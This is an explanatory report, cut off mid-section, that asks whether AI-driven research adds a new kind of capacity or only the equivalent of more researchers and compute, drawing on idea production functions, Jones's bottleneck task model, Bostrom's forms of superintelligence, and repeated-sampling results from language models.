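# Does AI-driven research add a new kind of capacity, or only more researchers and compute?

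## What would count as a new kind of research capacity?

Scientists have used artificial intelligence (AI) for decades, at first mostly to sort data and now also to propose hypotheses, write code, prove theorems and direct laboratory robots. Forecasters of AI's effect on science usually begin by counting a system that does a researcher's work as another researcher and one that does a machine's work as another machine. *AI and the Economy* (2026) adds a third category, human capital, which here means people's skill at using AI. Economists used all three categories long before AI.

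Whether AI adds a new kind of research capacity matters for forecasting. Governments and firms have been hiring researchers and buying equipment for generations, and economists have measured the results. If AI only adds more of the same, those measurements still apply. A forecaster can estimate how many researchers AI is worth and put that number into an idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of new ideas from the inputs to research. But if AI yields results that no addition of people and machines would have produced, the old measurements may mislead, because they don't cover such results. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points to one way this could happen. The standard formula adds up all research effort into a single number, so it assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. He finds that implausible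 for AI research. A forecaster who uses such a formula assumes, before looking at any evidence, that AI adds no new kind of capacity.

Publication counts can't show whether AI adds a new kind of capacity either. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Hao and colleagues on scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. We would expect roughly the same increase in papers from tripling the number of scientists, and the adopters may have been more productive to begin with. The narrowing of topics is a real effect that publication counts miss, but it is a change in what scientists choose to study, and people could have studied those topics without AI.

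A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and it learns the strengths of the connections between them from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A general-purpose model is a large AI model, usually built on language, that can attempt tasks in many fields. Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring each action it tries and adjusting it to score higher. A research agent is a general-purpose model that carries out a sequence of research steps using tools such as code or laboratory robots. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring different systems in the same way.

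### The test and its three answers

The human equivalent of a result that scientists obtained with AI is the additional researcher-years and conventional computing they would have needed to get the same result in the same time without AI.

Sometimes it is feasible to hire enough people to do what a program does. Suppose a program transcribes an office's 300 hours of recorded interviews over a weekend. If a typist needs four hours for each hour of tape, a hundred typists could produce the same transcripts in twelve hours each. The program is still cheaper and less trouble, which may matter a great deal to the office.

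Sometimes adding enough people to match a system is possible only in theory. Suppose a translation service handles a hundred billion words a day, and a human translator manages 2,500. Matching the service would take 40 million translators. Some person could have translated each sentence, but no society could find, train and pay that many people to do it, so in practice the service differs from a larger workforce.

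Sometimes the difference is one of principle, because no number of people and conventional machines would produce the result that AI does. Similarly, if nobody in a crowd can jump higher than one metre, adding more of the same jumpers will not get anyone over a two-metre bar, because jumps do not add up.

The high jump also shows why a difference in principle is so hard to establish. The example works only because the sport forbids ladders, and research has no such rule. A team that cannot solve a problem by one method can try another, build an instrument, or use a clumsier method that takes more people. Anyone who claims that no number of researchers could have found a result therefore has to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Past failure is some evidence for such a claim, especially if many able people tried hard, but it is much weaker evidence if few people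 tried.

*Superintelligence is already here, today*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes a project that connected GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to an autonomous laboratory at the biotechnology firm Ginkgo. The model proposed experiments, the laboratory ran them, and the results fed into the next round. The cost of producing a protein fell by 40%. A commentator quoted in the post says the system tested 6,000 combinations a round, while a human researcher might test 20 to 30 in a good month. On those figures, one round equals 17 to 25 years of one person's work, or a month's work for 200 to 300 researchers. The commentator's own total, about 150 years of laboratory work, would take some 1,800 researchers a month. A team of that size would be large and expensive, but attainable. Even this comparison overstates what the AI contributed, because robots did the physical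 work and could have run combinations that an ordinary statistical method had picked.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). By superintelligence he means an intellect that greatly outperforms people in practically every field, and he describes three forms of it: speed, collective and quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide to that part of the book, compares them with the ways in which a baker can improve. A baker can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. (The guide's writer suspects that the collective form is mainly a means to the other two.)

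A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagines a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in one working day. The result of the test depends on whether the work can be divided. If it can, a fast mind is equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, and whether the increase is attainable depends on that number. If each step has to wait for the one before, extra people hardly help. In the discussion guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, one person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one.

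It seems more sensible to treat a very long delay as a difference in practice, since the slower people would reach the same results eventually, and to keep "in principle" for results that people would not reach however long they worked. Taken literally, the words "in the same time" would make every such case a difference in principle. Thinking faster also doesn't speed up the parts of research that happen outside the mind, such as growing a cell culture. Where the culture is the bottleneck (the step that limits the whole because other steps cannot make up for it), most of the advantage disappears.

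Collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom illustrates it with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. MegaEarth fits the test almost exactly because it is an increase in researchers, but an unattainable one, which makes it an example of the difference in practice. Bostrom thinks collective superintelligence does best on problems that split into parts which people can solve and check separately.

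Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". It is the only one of the three that could make a difference in principle on the terms above. Bostrom expects there to be problems that no number of ordinary people could solve, either because the parts depend on one another so heavily that nobody can check a step on its own, or because the problems require concepts too deep or too complicated for people to find or use. He does not claim to know which problems these are. A quality superintelligence could also work on other problems, and if it solved one that a thousand chemists would also have solved, it would only have saved them work.

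Bostrom's evidence for the quality form is mostly analogy. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, yet they have no complex language and make no long-term plans, so human achievement must owe a good deal to how human brains work. Perhaps another kind of mind could surpass ours as much as ours surpasses an elephant's. Bostrom admits that the concept is murky, since nobody has met an intelligence well above the top of the human range.

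A serious objection, a version of which Bostrom raises in a note, is that a person with unlimited paper and time can carry out any computation a machine can, step by step, while an elephant cannot. On this view, people crossed the only threshold that matters long ago, and everything beyond it is a question of speed. Bostrom replies that performance with finite memory in reasonable time is what counts. He says a person of below-average intelligence could be taught to execute a program by hand, but would presumably still never come up with general relativity. The reply is fair, but it means that "impossible in principle" has to mean out of reach for people who work with their own understanding and the tools they already had, rather than logically impossible.

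Bostrom's categories describe whole minds, and existing AI systems fit them badly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against ranking intelligences on a single scale from lower to higher. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and reducing that ability to one number requires arbitrary choices about which tasks count most. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and to mix striking insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within one field. The extreme case is a narrow superhuman system such as a chess program, which outperforms every person at one kind of task and cannot do most others.

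If they are right, there is no single answer to how many researchers an AI system is worth. It might be worth forty million people at one step of a project and less than one at the next. The test therefore has to apply to particular results, not to AI as a whole. There could still be a large gap in ability between AI and people. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that intelligence is not one quantity but points out that people still outclass chimpanzees.

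### What counts as conventional computing

Because AI runs on computers, the test is uninformative if "more computing" can include more machines running the AI program itself. Some finite number of machines could then reproduce any AI result. Conventional computing therefore has to mean more machines running older methods: simulation from known physical laws, exhaustive search, standard statistics, and other programs whose steps people wrote out.

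The same restriction has to apply to the people, so the comparison is with people who do the science themselves. A crowd that worked through an AI program by hand would just be running the AI very slowly. Building an AI to do the science can't count either. Bostrom distinguishes what an intellect can do directly from what it could do by first building a better intellect, and he grants that people can eventually do indirectly whatever a superintelligence can. More researchers might well have invented the AI sooner, but if that counted, every AI result would indirectly be a human result and there would be no question left to answer.

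Tadepalli distinguishes three uses of compute in AI research: training compute for creating a model, inference compute for running it, and experimental compute for testing research ideas. When a research agent is compared with a human team, training and inference compute count as the agent's resources, but both may use experimental compute. If the agent gets a better result with ten times as much experimental compute, a fair comparison would give the humans the same amount.

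The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians could not prove it until the 1970s, when a group of them reduced it to a very large number of separate cases and had a computer check them. The Noahpinion post describes this as a mental task that people could not do. Under the test it is a difference in practice, since a patient mathematician could have checked any one of the cases, but there were too many to check them all. The program also followed rules that people had written, so it now counts as conventional computing. If an AI system proved another theorem by the same sort of checking, it would not add a new kind of capacity, because additional conventional computers could do the same work.

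The boundary is still blurred. The post also describes language models as the product of statistical regressions and a very large amount of computing power, and regression is older than the electronic computer. A determined sceptic could say that AI is itself an old method on bigger machines. The best defence is to name the rival method in each case. For AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, the rivals were laboratory measurement and physical simulation. The answer then depends on a comparison that people can check, and much less on how they define "AI".

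### Telescopes

In 1610 Galileo reported four moons circling Jupiter, which he had seen through a telescope. Astronomers using the naked eye would not have found them, no matter how many had looked or for how long. By the standard set out above, the telescope made a difference in principle to the astronomers of its day. Microscopes and particle detectors have done the same for other fields.

A new research capacity need not be peculiar to AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), for example, treats AI as "a scientific instrument and epistemic technology". Its findings cover only papers that name an AI method, so they exclude AI used in the background for writing or ideas. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) goes further and calls the present "a genuinely new situation in the history of scientific research", because AI systems can now carry out, with considerable autonomy, research activities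 that only human scientists used to perform. That may well be historically new, but under the test it counts against a new capacity, because more scientists could replace a system that closely mirrors what they do. The telescope has a better claim to have added a capacity that astronomers lacked, since it did not mirror anything they did.

The average returns to research that economists have measured already include the effects of instruments such as the electron microscope and the gene sequencer. Each made possible some results that no number of people could have obtained without it. If AI were one more such instrument, useful in one field and slow to spread, forecasters could rely on those averages about as much as before. The averages would fail as a guide if AI made such results possible in many fields at once, or much faster than earlier instruments did.

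## How do economic models treat AI in research?

Economists forecast the pace of research with an idea production function, and most versions go back to Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, write Romer's form as

Ȧ = ω × A × S

In the equation Ȧ = ω × A × S, A is the stock of existing ideas, Ȧ ("A-dot") is the rate at which researchers add new ones, S is the number of researchers, and ω is their productivity. A appears on the right because researchers build on what others have found. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, ω × S. If a thousand researchers enlarge the stock by 1% a year, two thousand enlarge it by 2%.

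The formula has no term for machines. In Romer's model, the stock of human capital (people's skills and training) determines growth. In a related paper, Romer (1990) showed that a country could build up physical capital faster without affecting the rate of technological change. AI therefore has to enter the formula as either an addition to S or an increase in ω. Because the formula multiplies the two, doubling ω has the same effect as doubling S, so some number of extra researchers could match any productivity gain from AI.

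Growth has not risen with S in the way the formula predicts. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated ω by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) summarises their finding that between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. On those figures, ω fell by about 95%. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this is a demanding measure, because researchers must keep adding the same percentage to a growing stock. Someone who produces more new ideas in a year than her predecessor did can still count as less productive.

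Economists now usually write the falling productivity into the formula:

Ȧ/A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so multiplying the number of researchers by 100 makes research only about 30 times faster. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and they set it at 2.4. With those values, each time the technology level doubles, maintaining the same growth rate requires about nine times as many researchers.

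### AI as extra researchers

Some forecasts leave AI out of this formula. Agrawal and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise the economy's overall productivity by at most 0.55% over ten years. His estimate excludes any revolution in the process of science because he thought it unlikely within that time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse count AI as part of research effort, S. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much, and they ask how much total effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress into a decade. Progress at ten times the usual rate initially takes about 21.5 times as many researchers, since 21.5^0.75 ≈ 10. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort must keep growing by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase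 of about 620-fold. They conservatively project that research effort would grow ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula is the purest case of counting AI as people. They say that specialised programs already advance some fields far more than extra researchers would, and that nobody will be limited to AI systems with a human range of skills, but their formula includes neither point.

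Research also needs laboratories, materials and time for experiments. In a second version of its formula, the paper therefore models research effort as cognitive labour raised to the power 0.7, multiplied by physical inputs raised to the power 0.3. If the physical inputs stay fixed, the initial jump in cognitive labour has to be about 3.7 times larger than before. The paper allows for a factor of ten to be safe, which brings the required increase to roughly ten-thousand-fold, still far below ten-million-fold. In a harsher variant, given in a footnote, many experiments have to wait for earlier ones to finish, and a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress only about thirteen times as fast. The paper concedes that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear, especially once ideas also get harder to find.

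### Jones's task model

Benjamin Jones thinks research seldom works like a formula that multiplies cognitive labour by physical inputs, in which enough of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) divides research into tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines, and asks how fast a laboratory with a fixed budget can make progress. His machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI.

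The answer depends on three quantities. One is the share of tasks that machines do. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. Another is how productive the machines are at those tasks. The last is θ (theta), the bottleneck parameter, which governs how far strength at one task makes up for weakness at another:

progress = constant × (average over all tasks of output^θ)^(1/θ)

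At θ = 1 this is the ordinary average. At θ = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the outputs together as MacAskill and Moorhouse do. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as θ falls towards minus infinity only the weakest task counts. Suppose two equally important tasks both have an output of 1, and one then improves without limit. The ordinary average and the geometric mean also grow without limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

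When work is done in sequence, the overall speedup is the harmonic mean of the speedups at each stage, weighted by how long each stage originally took. If a project takes six months of experiments and then six months of analysis, even instant analysis would only halve the total time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Official figures for the United States and other rich countries put wages at about two thirds of research spending, which leaves a third for machines and everything else. With θ = −1, the value Jones uses in his main examples, progress would be 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. This is the product of two gains, each a factor of 1.5. First, the laboratory would no longer need to spend a third of its budget on the machine tasks, so it could pay 1.5 times as many people to do the others. Second, the machine tasks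 would no longer take any time. In a laboratory that had divided its budget as well as possible, they would have taken a third of the total time, so removing them would make the work 1.5 times as fast.

Now suppose that AI also takes over 90% of the tasks people do, and is infinitely productive at those as well. The laboratory still employs 1.5 times as many people, but they now work on a tenth of their former tasks, so each task has 15 times as many people as before. The remaining tasks took up only a fifteenth of the original time, so progress is 15 × 15 = 225 times as fast. If AI instead takes over only 25% of the tasks people do, each remaining task has twice as many people. Those tasks took up half the original time, so progress is 2 × 2 = 4 times as fast.

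These are generous upper bounds. Jones assumes that people are equally productive at every task, so a statistician displaced by AI can go straight to running clinical trials. He also holds wages fixed, even though laboratories everywhere would be competing for the same staff. And AI is only one kind of machine. If it does half of the current machine tasks, infinite skill at them speeds up progress 1.44 times instead of 2.25. All these figures describe the initial jump. The long-run gain in overall economic growth would probably be smaller, because ideas get harder to find.

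The figures also depend heavily on θ. Jones's formula gives the following ceilings at other values, again with a third of spending on machines.

| θ | AI and other machines infinitely productive at current machine tasks | Also at 25% of human tasks | Also at 90% of human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 3.4 times | 8 times | 3,375 times |
| −1 | 2.25 times | 4 times | 225 times |
| −2 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 58 times |
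| Minus infinity | 1.5 times | 2 times | 15 times |

In every row, having AI take over more human tasks speeds up research much more than perfecting it at the tasks it already does. Jones's threshold for "transformative" AI is a tenfold speedup in progress. At θ = −1, AI cannot reach that threshold, however productive it is, unless it takes over about half of human research tasks. If it takes over 60%, the machines must become about 100 times as productive, and at 80%, about 10 times. The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would fall short of the threshold if people still had to do more than half of their present research tasks outside the datacenter.

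The last few human tasks matter even more over the long run. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* explains a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) in which every task is essential and automation keeps advancing but never finishes. In his simplified version, each technological advance takes twice as many hours of work on every task as the one before. The number of inventors grows by 0.7% a year, and automation moves people out of other tasks at 2.3% a year, so the workforce on each remaining task grows by 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years. Each advance therefore takes about 23 years, whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%. If machines did every task, the economy could build its own inventors, and growth would accelerate as long as the number of inventors rose faster than the difficulty of inventing.

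### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Jones takes θ = −1 from his 2019 work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They fitted a formula of this kind to research in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, looking at how the results varied with who took part. They found θ below zero in every field, with a median of about −1.

The estimate is the best available, but it measures how researchers depend on one another. Jones says the same principles apply to machines. He may be right, but a weak colleague and a shortage of experiments could hold a project back to different degrees. His first informal argument is that a single mistake at a critical step often ruins a whole project, which implies that θ is zero or lower. His second is that computers are vastly better than people at arithmetic but have not sped up economics to anything like the same degree.

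The disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse is largely about θ. They give physical inputs a weight of 30% and in effect set θ at zero, so more cognitive labour always helps. If physical inputs take 30% of spending and θ is −1, unlimited cognitive labour speeds up research about 11 times at most, even after the laboratory has moved its whole budget to equipment and experiments. That is barely above the tenfold rate they need, and it doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

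MacAskill and Moorhouse also disagree with Jones about how progress in different fields adds up. They hold that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could deliver a century's worth of it even if medicine made no progress. Jones expects slow fields to hold back the economy just as slow tasks hold back a field. MacAskill and Moorhouse are right if progress means the number of discoveries, but Jones has the better case on living standards, because people still need medicine when software becomes cheap. Agrawal and colleagues cite a similar calculation by another economist, Charles Jones, that if cognitive labour accounts for about a third of the economy, automating all of it without limit would raise output by only 50%.

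### When people cannot do a task at all

Benjamin Jones assumes that people can do every research task and that machines only do some of them at lower cost. He mentions telescopes as machines that outperform human senses, but his model treats a telescope as a cheaper way of looking, which implies that enough astronomers could have found Jupiter's moons with the naked eye. The assumption rules out a difference in principle between machines and more researchers, whatever numbers are put into the model. More researchers could match even the 225-fold acceleration, because progress in the model is proportional to the budget, and 225 times the budget would buy the same result.

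The following extension is original to this report. It changes only one of Jones's assumptions, by allowing people to be worse at some tasks than at others.

If a laboratory has 100 people and no machines, θ is still −1, and people are only a millionth as productive at 1% of the essential tasks as at the rest, the best allocation puts about nine tenths of the staff on that 1%. The laboratory still progresses about 120 times more slowly than it would if people were equally good at everything. Making up the loss would take about 12,000 people, which is attainable. If people are a trillionth as productive at those tasks, it would take ten billion, more than the world's population, so adding people could make up the loss in principle but not in practice. If their productivity is exactly zero, adding people cannot make up the loss even in principle, because total output stays at zero until someone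 builds a machine that can do those tasks.

Jones notes that when θ is zero or below and some share of the inputs is zero, the system produces nothing. He uses this to illustrate the strength of bottlenecks and does not apply it to people's abilities.

If AI makes it possible to do a research task that nobody could do before, the change cannot be described as a speed-up, because the earlier rate of output was zero and any multiple of zero is still zero. Forecasters who multiply past progress by some factor for AI will therefore miss it. They will not find it in past data either, because a result that nobody could reach leaves no papers or patents to measure.

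The extension does not make such tasks easier to identify, because researchers who can't do one step may still find a route that avoids it. Once a machine can do the task, the usual bottlenecks again limit progress. A program might propose a drug that no chemist could have designed, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials. So AI could add a new kind of capacity without adding much to growth.

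### AI as better search

Agrawal and colleagues treat AI as an aid to searching through combinations. They keep Romer's formula but split ω into the product of four factors: productivity at generating questions, generating ideas, designing candidates, and testing them. In drug discovery, for example, a team has to decide which malfunctioning protein to target, think of a way to act on it, choose a molecule, and test whether it works.

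Some economists expect AI to help drug research most with the choice of molecule. In their model, exactly one molecule works, and the team tests candidates until it finds that one. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, puts the number of drug-like molecules at about 10^60 (a 1 followed by 60 zeros), so picking at random has almost no chance of success. A program that has learned from earlier successes can propose better candidates. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the team can expect to run about a thousand tests. But experienced chemists don't pick at random, so the program's success rate should be compared with the rate they achieve using older software.

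In this stage of the model, the productivity of design is the probability that a candidate succeeds, so it can't go above 1. If one candidate in ten now succeeds, perfect design would raise productivity tenfold, and after that only faster testing would help. Oettl describes such a shift in drug discovery, where AI has sped up design and the bottleneck has moved to clinical trials, which take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug.

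Of the four treatments, Agrawal and colleagues' leaves the most room for a new kind of capacity. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thinks AI can solve a design problem if there are too many combinations to try them all, the goal is clear enough to train a program on, and enough data exists or can be simulated. He hypothesizes that many such problems cannot be solved by other means. If a problem cannot, human productivity at its design stage is zero or close to it, and so is the total, because the four factors multiply. Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the problem.

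Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI has no dramatic effect at the stage of generating ideas. A stock of A ideas allows 2^A − 1 combinations, so ten ideas allow 1,023 and twenty allow more than a million. They assume that researchers can search only a number of combinations proportional to A, which keeps their formula in line with Romer's. If AI allowed researchers to search even a fixed share of all combinations, growth would explode. They deliberately restrict themselves to steady growth because explosive growth is trivially easy to produce in such models. The restriction is sensible, but it means that we can't use their model to learn how far AI widens the search.

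Agrawal and colleagues also assume that human judgment, the ability to see which facts and possibilities matter, will remain necessary for the next ten years or so. One of their examples is a study by Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) of how judges decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. The defendant's face predicted the decision well, but nobody knew which features mattered. An algorithm altered photographs of defendants to make release more likely. People then compared each altered picture with the original and named two differences, how well groomed the person looked and how full the face was. Agrawal and colleagues think that someone looking through the original photographs would be unlikely to notice the second. The algorithm found the pattern, and people put it into words that other researchers could test.

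Some of their other evidence for the assumption is weaker. They cite ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which individual people score 60%. AI systems' scores rose from the low single digits in 2025 to 54.2% by January 2026, and a gap that closes so quickly is poor support for an assumption about the next ten years.

### AI as a new method of invention

In 2019 Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern asked whether machine learning is an invention in the method of invention, meaning a new way of doing research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) ask the same about generative AI in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. An ordinary invention raises productivity growth while people adopt it, and then the effect fades. A better research method, which raises ω in Romer's formula, makes later inventions cheaper, so growth stays higher for longer.

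Methods of invention include the microscope, which showed people things they could not otherwise see, and the word processor, which saved them some typing. If AI is a method of invention, we can therefore infer how long its benefits may last, but not whether people could have had the results without it. Baily and colleagues regard whether people could have done so as unsettled for generative AI. Some researchers think it learns the underlying structure of what it models. Others think it relies on a "bag of heuristics", in which case it would have no model of that structure and could not state a fundamental law.

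Most of their evidence is about how widely AI is used. The number of AI patents has increased, and since 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research. They consider this evidence suggestive, and they warn that the benefits of earlier machine learning may be waning. If so, generative AI would have to contribute as much as machine learning did just to keep growth at its current rate.

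Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, look for the effect in official statistics using growth accounting, which divides output growth among its sources. In the United States, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by an average of 2% a year from 2017 to 2024. Software products and software research contributed half of that growth, and half of the 1.2-percentage-point increase in the growth rate from 2012–2017. Software includes payroll systems and video games as well as AI, so these figures do not isolate AI's contribution. Growth accounting also measures the value of output, so a dollar of output counts the same whether or not more programmers could have produced it.

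## Can many weaker researchers replace a stronger one?

To add up research effort, a forecaster has to decide how many weaker researchers equal one stronger one. If a gifted chemist does the work of three ordinary chemists, the forecaster counts her as three. But this ratio may not be fixed. Mathematics shows what the ratio would depend on, and AI makes it possible to measure, because a model can attempt the same problem ten thousand times.

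### Discovery as a series of draws

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) treats research as sampling. Researchers draw possible new production techniques from a probability distribution, and the technological frontier consists of the best techniques drawn so far. A draw leads to a patent only if it beats the current best.

Such records become rarer, whatever the distribution. The hundredth draw has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being the best so far, since each of the hundred is equally likely to be the best, and the thousandth has a one-in-a-thousand chance. A fixed number of researchers will therefore set fewer records each year, and the workforce has to grow by a steady percentage to keep the number of records per year constant. Kortum wanted to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while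 research employment rose sixfold.

How much the best draw improves with more draws depends on the distribution. On a bell curve, the best of 10 draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean. The best of 100 is 2.5 above, the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above, and the best of a million is only 4.9 above. If extreme draws are more common than on a bell curve, extra draws improve the best one by more.

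As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the quality of each researcher's ideas follows a bell curve, and a breakthrough needs an idea 5 standard deviations above the average researcher's mean. Each idea from an average researcher has about one chance in 3.5 million of being a breakthrough. If a researcher's mean is 1 standard deviation higher, each of her ideas has about one chance in 32,000, so it would take about 110 average researchers to match her expected number of breakthroughs. If her mean is 2 standard deviations higher, the chance is about one in 740, and it would take about 4,700.

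The numbers change with the difficulty of the problem.

| Quality needed, in standard deviations above the average researcher's mean | Chance per idea for an average researcher | Average researchers needed to match one whose mean is 1 higher | To match one whose mean is 2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 17 | 120 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 110 | 4,700 |
| 7 | 1 in 780 billion | 770 | 220,000 |

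On routine work, where half of an average researcher's ideas are good enough, the researcher whose mean is 1 higher is worth fewer than two average researchers. The example therefore supports Tadepalli's complaint about formulas that reduce all research effort to one number, because the right number depends on the problem.

A bell curve has no upper end, so in this example a finite number of weaker researchers is always enough to expect a success, though that number may be too large to be practical. If the weaker group's distribution stops below the threshold instead, no number of them will succeed. We can't tell from failures alone which case we are in. As a rule of thumb, a thousand independent failures rule out a success rate above about 0.3%, but the true rate could still be one in a million, or zero.

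The spread of a researcher's results matters as well as the mean. A researcher with an average mean but a 25% wider spread is as likely to make the 5-standard-deviation breakthrough as the researcher whose mean is 1 standard deviation higher. A group with more variable results can therefore outperform a steadier group with a higher mean on the hardest problems.

### What happened when research expanded

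The share of the US labour force that works in research has tripled since the 1960s. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that this growth lowered the average ability of researchers by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Their estimate is also about half in a later version of the paper, which uses data to 2021.

Nobody measured these researchers' ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. Surveys that follow the same graduates over time show that people who leave research earn less than those who stay. If the people who move between jobs are those who were close to not choosing research, the marginal researcher is weaker than the average one. Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the decline to the expansion of college education. Among graduates, selection slightly raised the average, because a shrinking share of them went into research.

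Tripling the share of the workforce in research while roughly halving researchers' average ability gives about 1.5 times as much research labour per worker in the economy. If the people who would have become researchers in 1960 are still in research and as able as ever, each additional recruit contributes about a quarter as much as one of them, well below the new average.

Ekerdt and Wu's estimate also changes forecasts of long-run growth. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen, and forecasters usually attribute the fall to ideas getting harder to find. If half of the fall comes from weaker recruits instead, that half should stop once the share of workers in research stops growing. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that a broad class of models then predicts long-run growth 1.85 times as high.

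However, in their model numbers can make up for ability. Total research labour is the sum of everyone's ability, so two researchers of half ability always equal one of full ability. In the draws example, by contrast, a recruit whose mean is 1 standard deviation below the average has about 1/290 of an average researcher's chance at the 5-standard-deviation breakthrough. The expansion of research could have raised ordinary output by half while adding almost nothing to the chance of the hardest results.

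A post on Noahpinion cites Ekerdt and Wu to argue that AI removes this limit, since anyone with more chips and data centres can run more AI researchers. Adding copies of a model does avoid dilution, because the thousandth copy is as able as the first, which is not true of the thousandth human recruit. But every copy draws from the same distribution, so running more of them doesn't raise the mean or widen the spread.

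### Kasparov against the World

Many attempts are useful only if somebody can pick out the good one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated chess player in the world, played one game over the internet against the World Team, which was open to anyone who cared to vote. The two sides took turns at a rate of one move a day, and four young players each recommended a move to the World Team before it voted (Marko and Haworth, 1999, *The Kasparov-World Match*).

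About 50,000 people took part in the game against Kasparov, and none of them was as strong as he was. On one occasion 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but he said that the game did not turn decisively in his favor until after the 51st, and that he had put more effort into it than into any other game.

Michael Nielsen's essay *Kasparov versus the World* credits the team's performance to coordination. Anatoly Karpov, another former world champion, had easily beaten an earlier, less organised World Team. This time Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old adviser, collected the best analysis from the public forum into a tree of moves and replies that everyone could consult. People stopped repeating one another's work, and stronger players began sending her their ideas. The team played her recommended move every time from the 10th to the 50th.

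A chess player who commented on the essay thinks the crowd hardly mattered and Kasparov was really playing Krush and Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster. He estimates that Kasparov was rated 300 to 400 points above Krush and 150 above Khalifman. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 150 points below an opponent can expect to score about 30%, and one rated 400 points below about 9%. The gap also narrows when players have a day for each move and can consult books. At that pace, the commenter would have favored three ordinary grandmasters working together over Kasparov. Nielsen replied that Krush had used suggestions from many people.

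The commenter probably explains the moves better, while Nielsen probably explains better how the team chose them. But this was only one game, the World lost it, and both sides used chess programs. It suggests that a well-organised group can play almost as well as a somewhat stronger individual, but gives little reason to think that 50,000 beginners could have done so.

The end of the game also shows where the draws model fails. Later computer analysis found that the position after the 50th move was a draw with best play, but the team lost because of one bad move, the 54th. When researchers screen chemicals for a catalyst, one success is enough and the failures only take up time. In a chess game or a long proof, every step has to be correct, so more good ideas don't make up for a mistake nobody catches.

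### Ten thousand attempts by one model

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model gives different answers to the same question. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used this in *Large Language Monkeys* to test how far more attempts can make up for less ability. They had models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

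On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in published software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt at each fault and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% and cost about $11 in total, while one attempt per fault with the stronger GPT-4o fixed 24% and cost $39.

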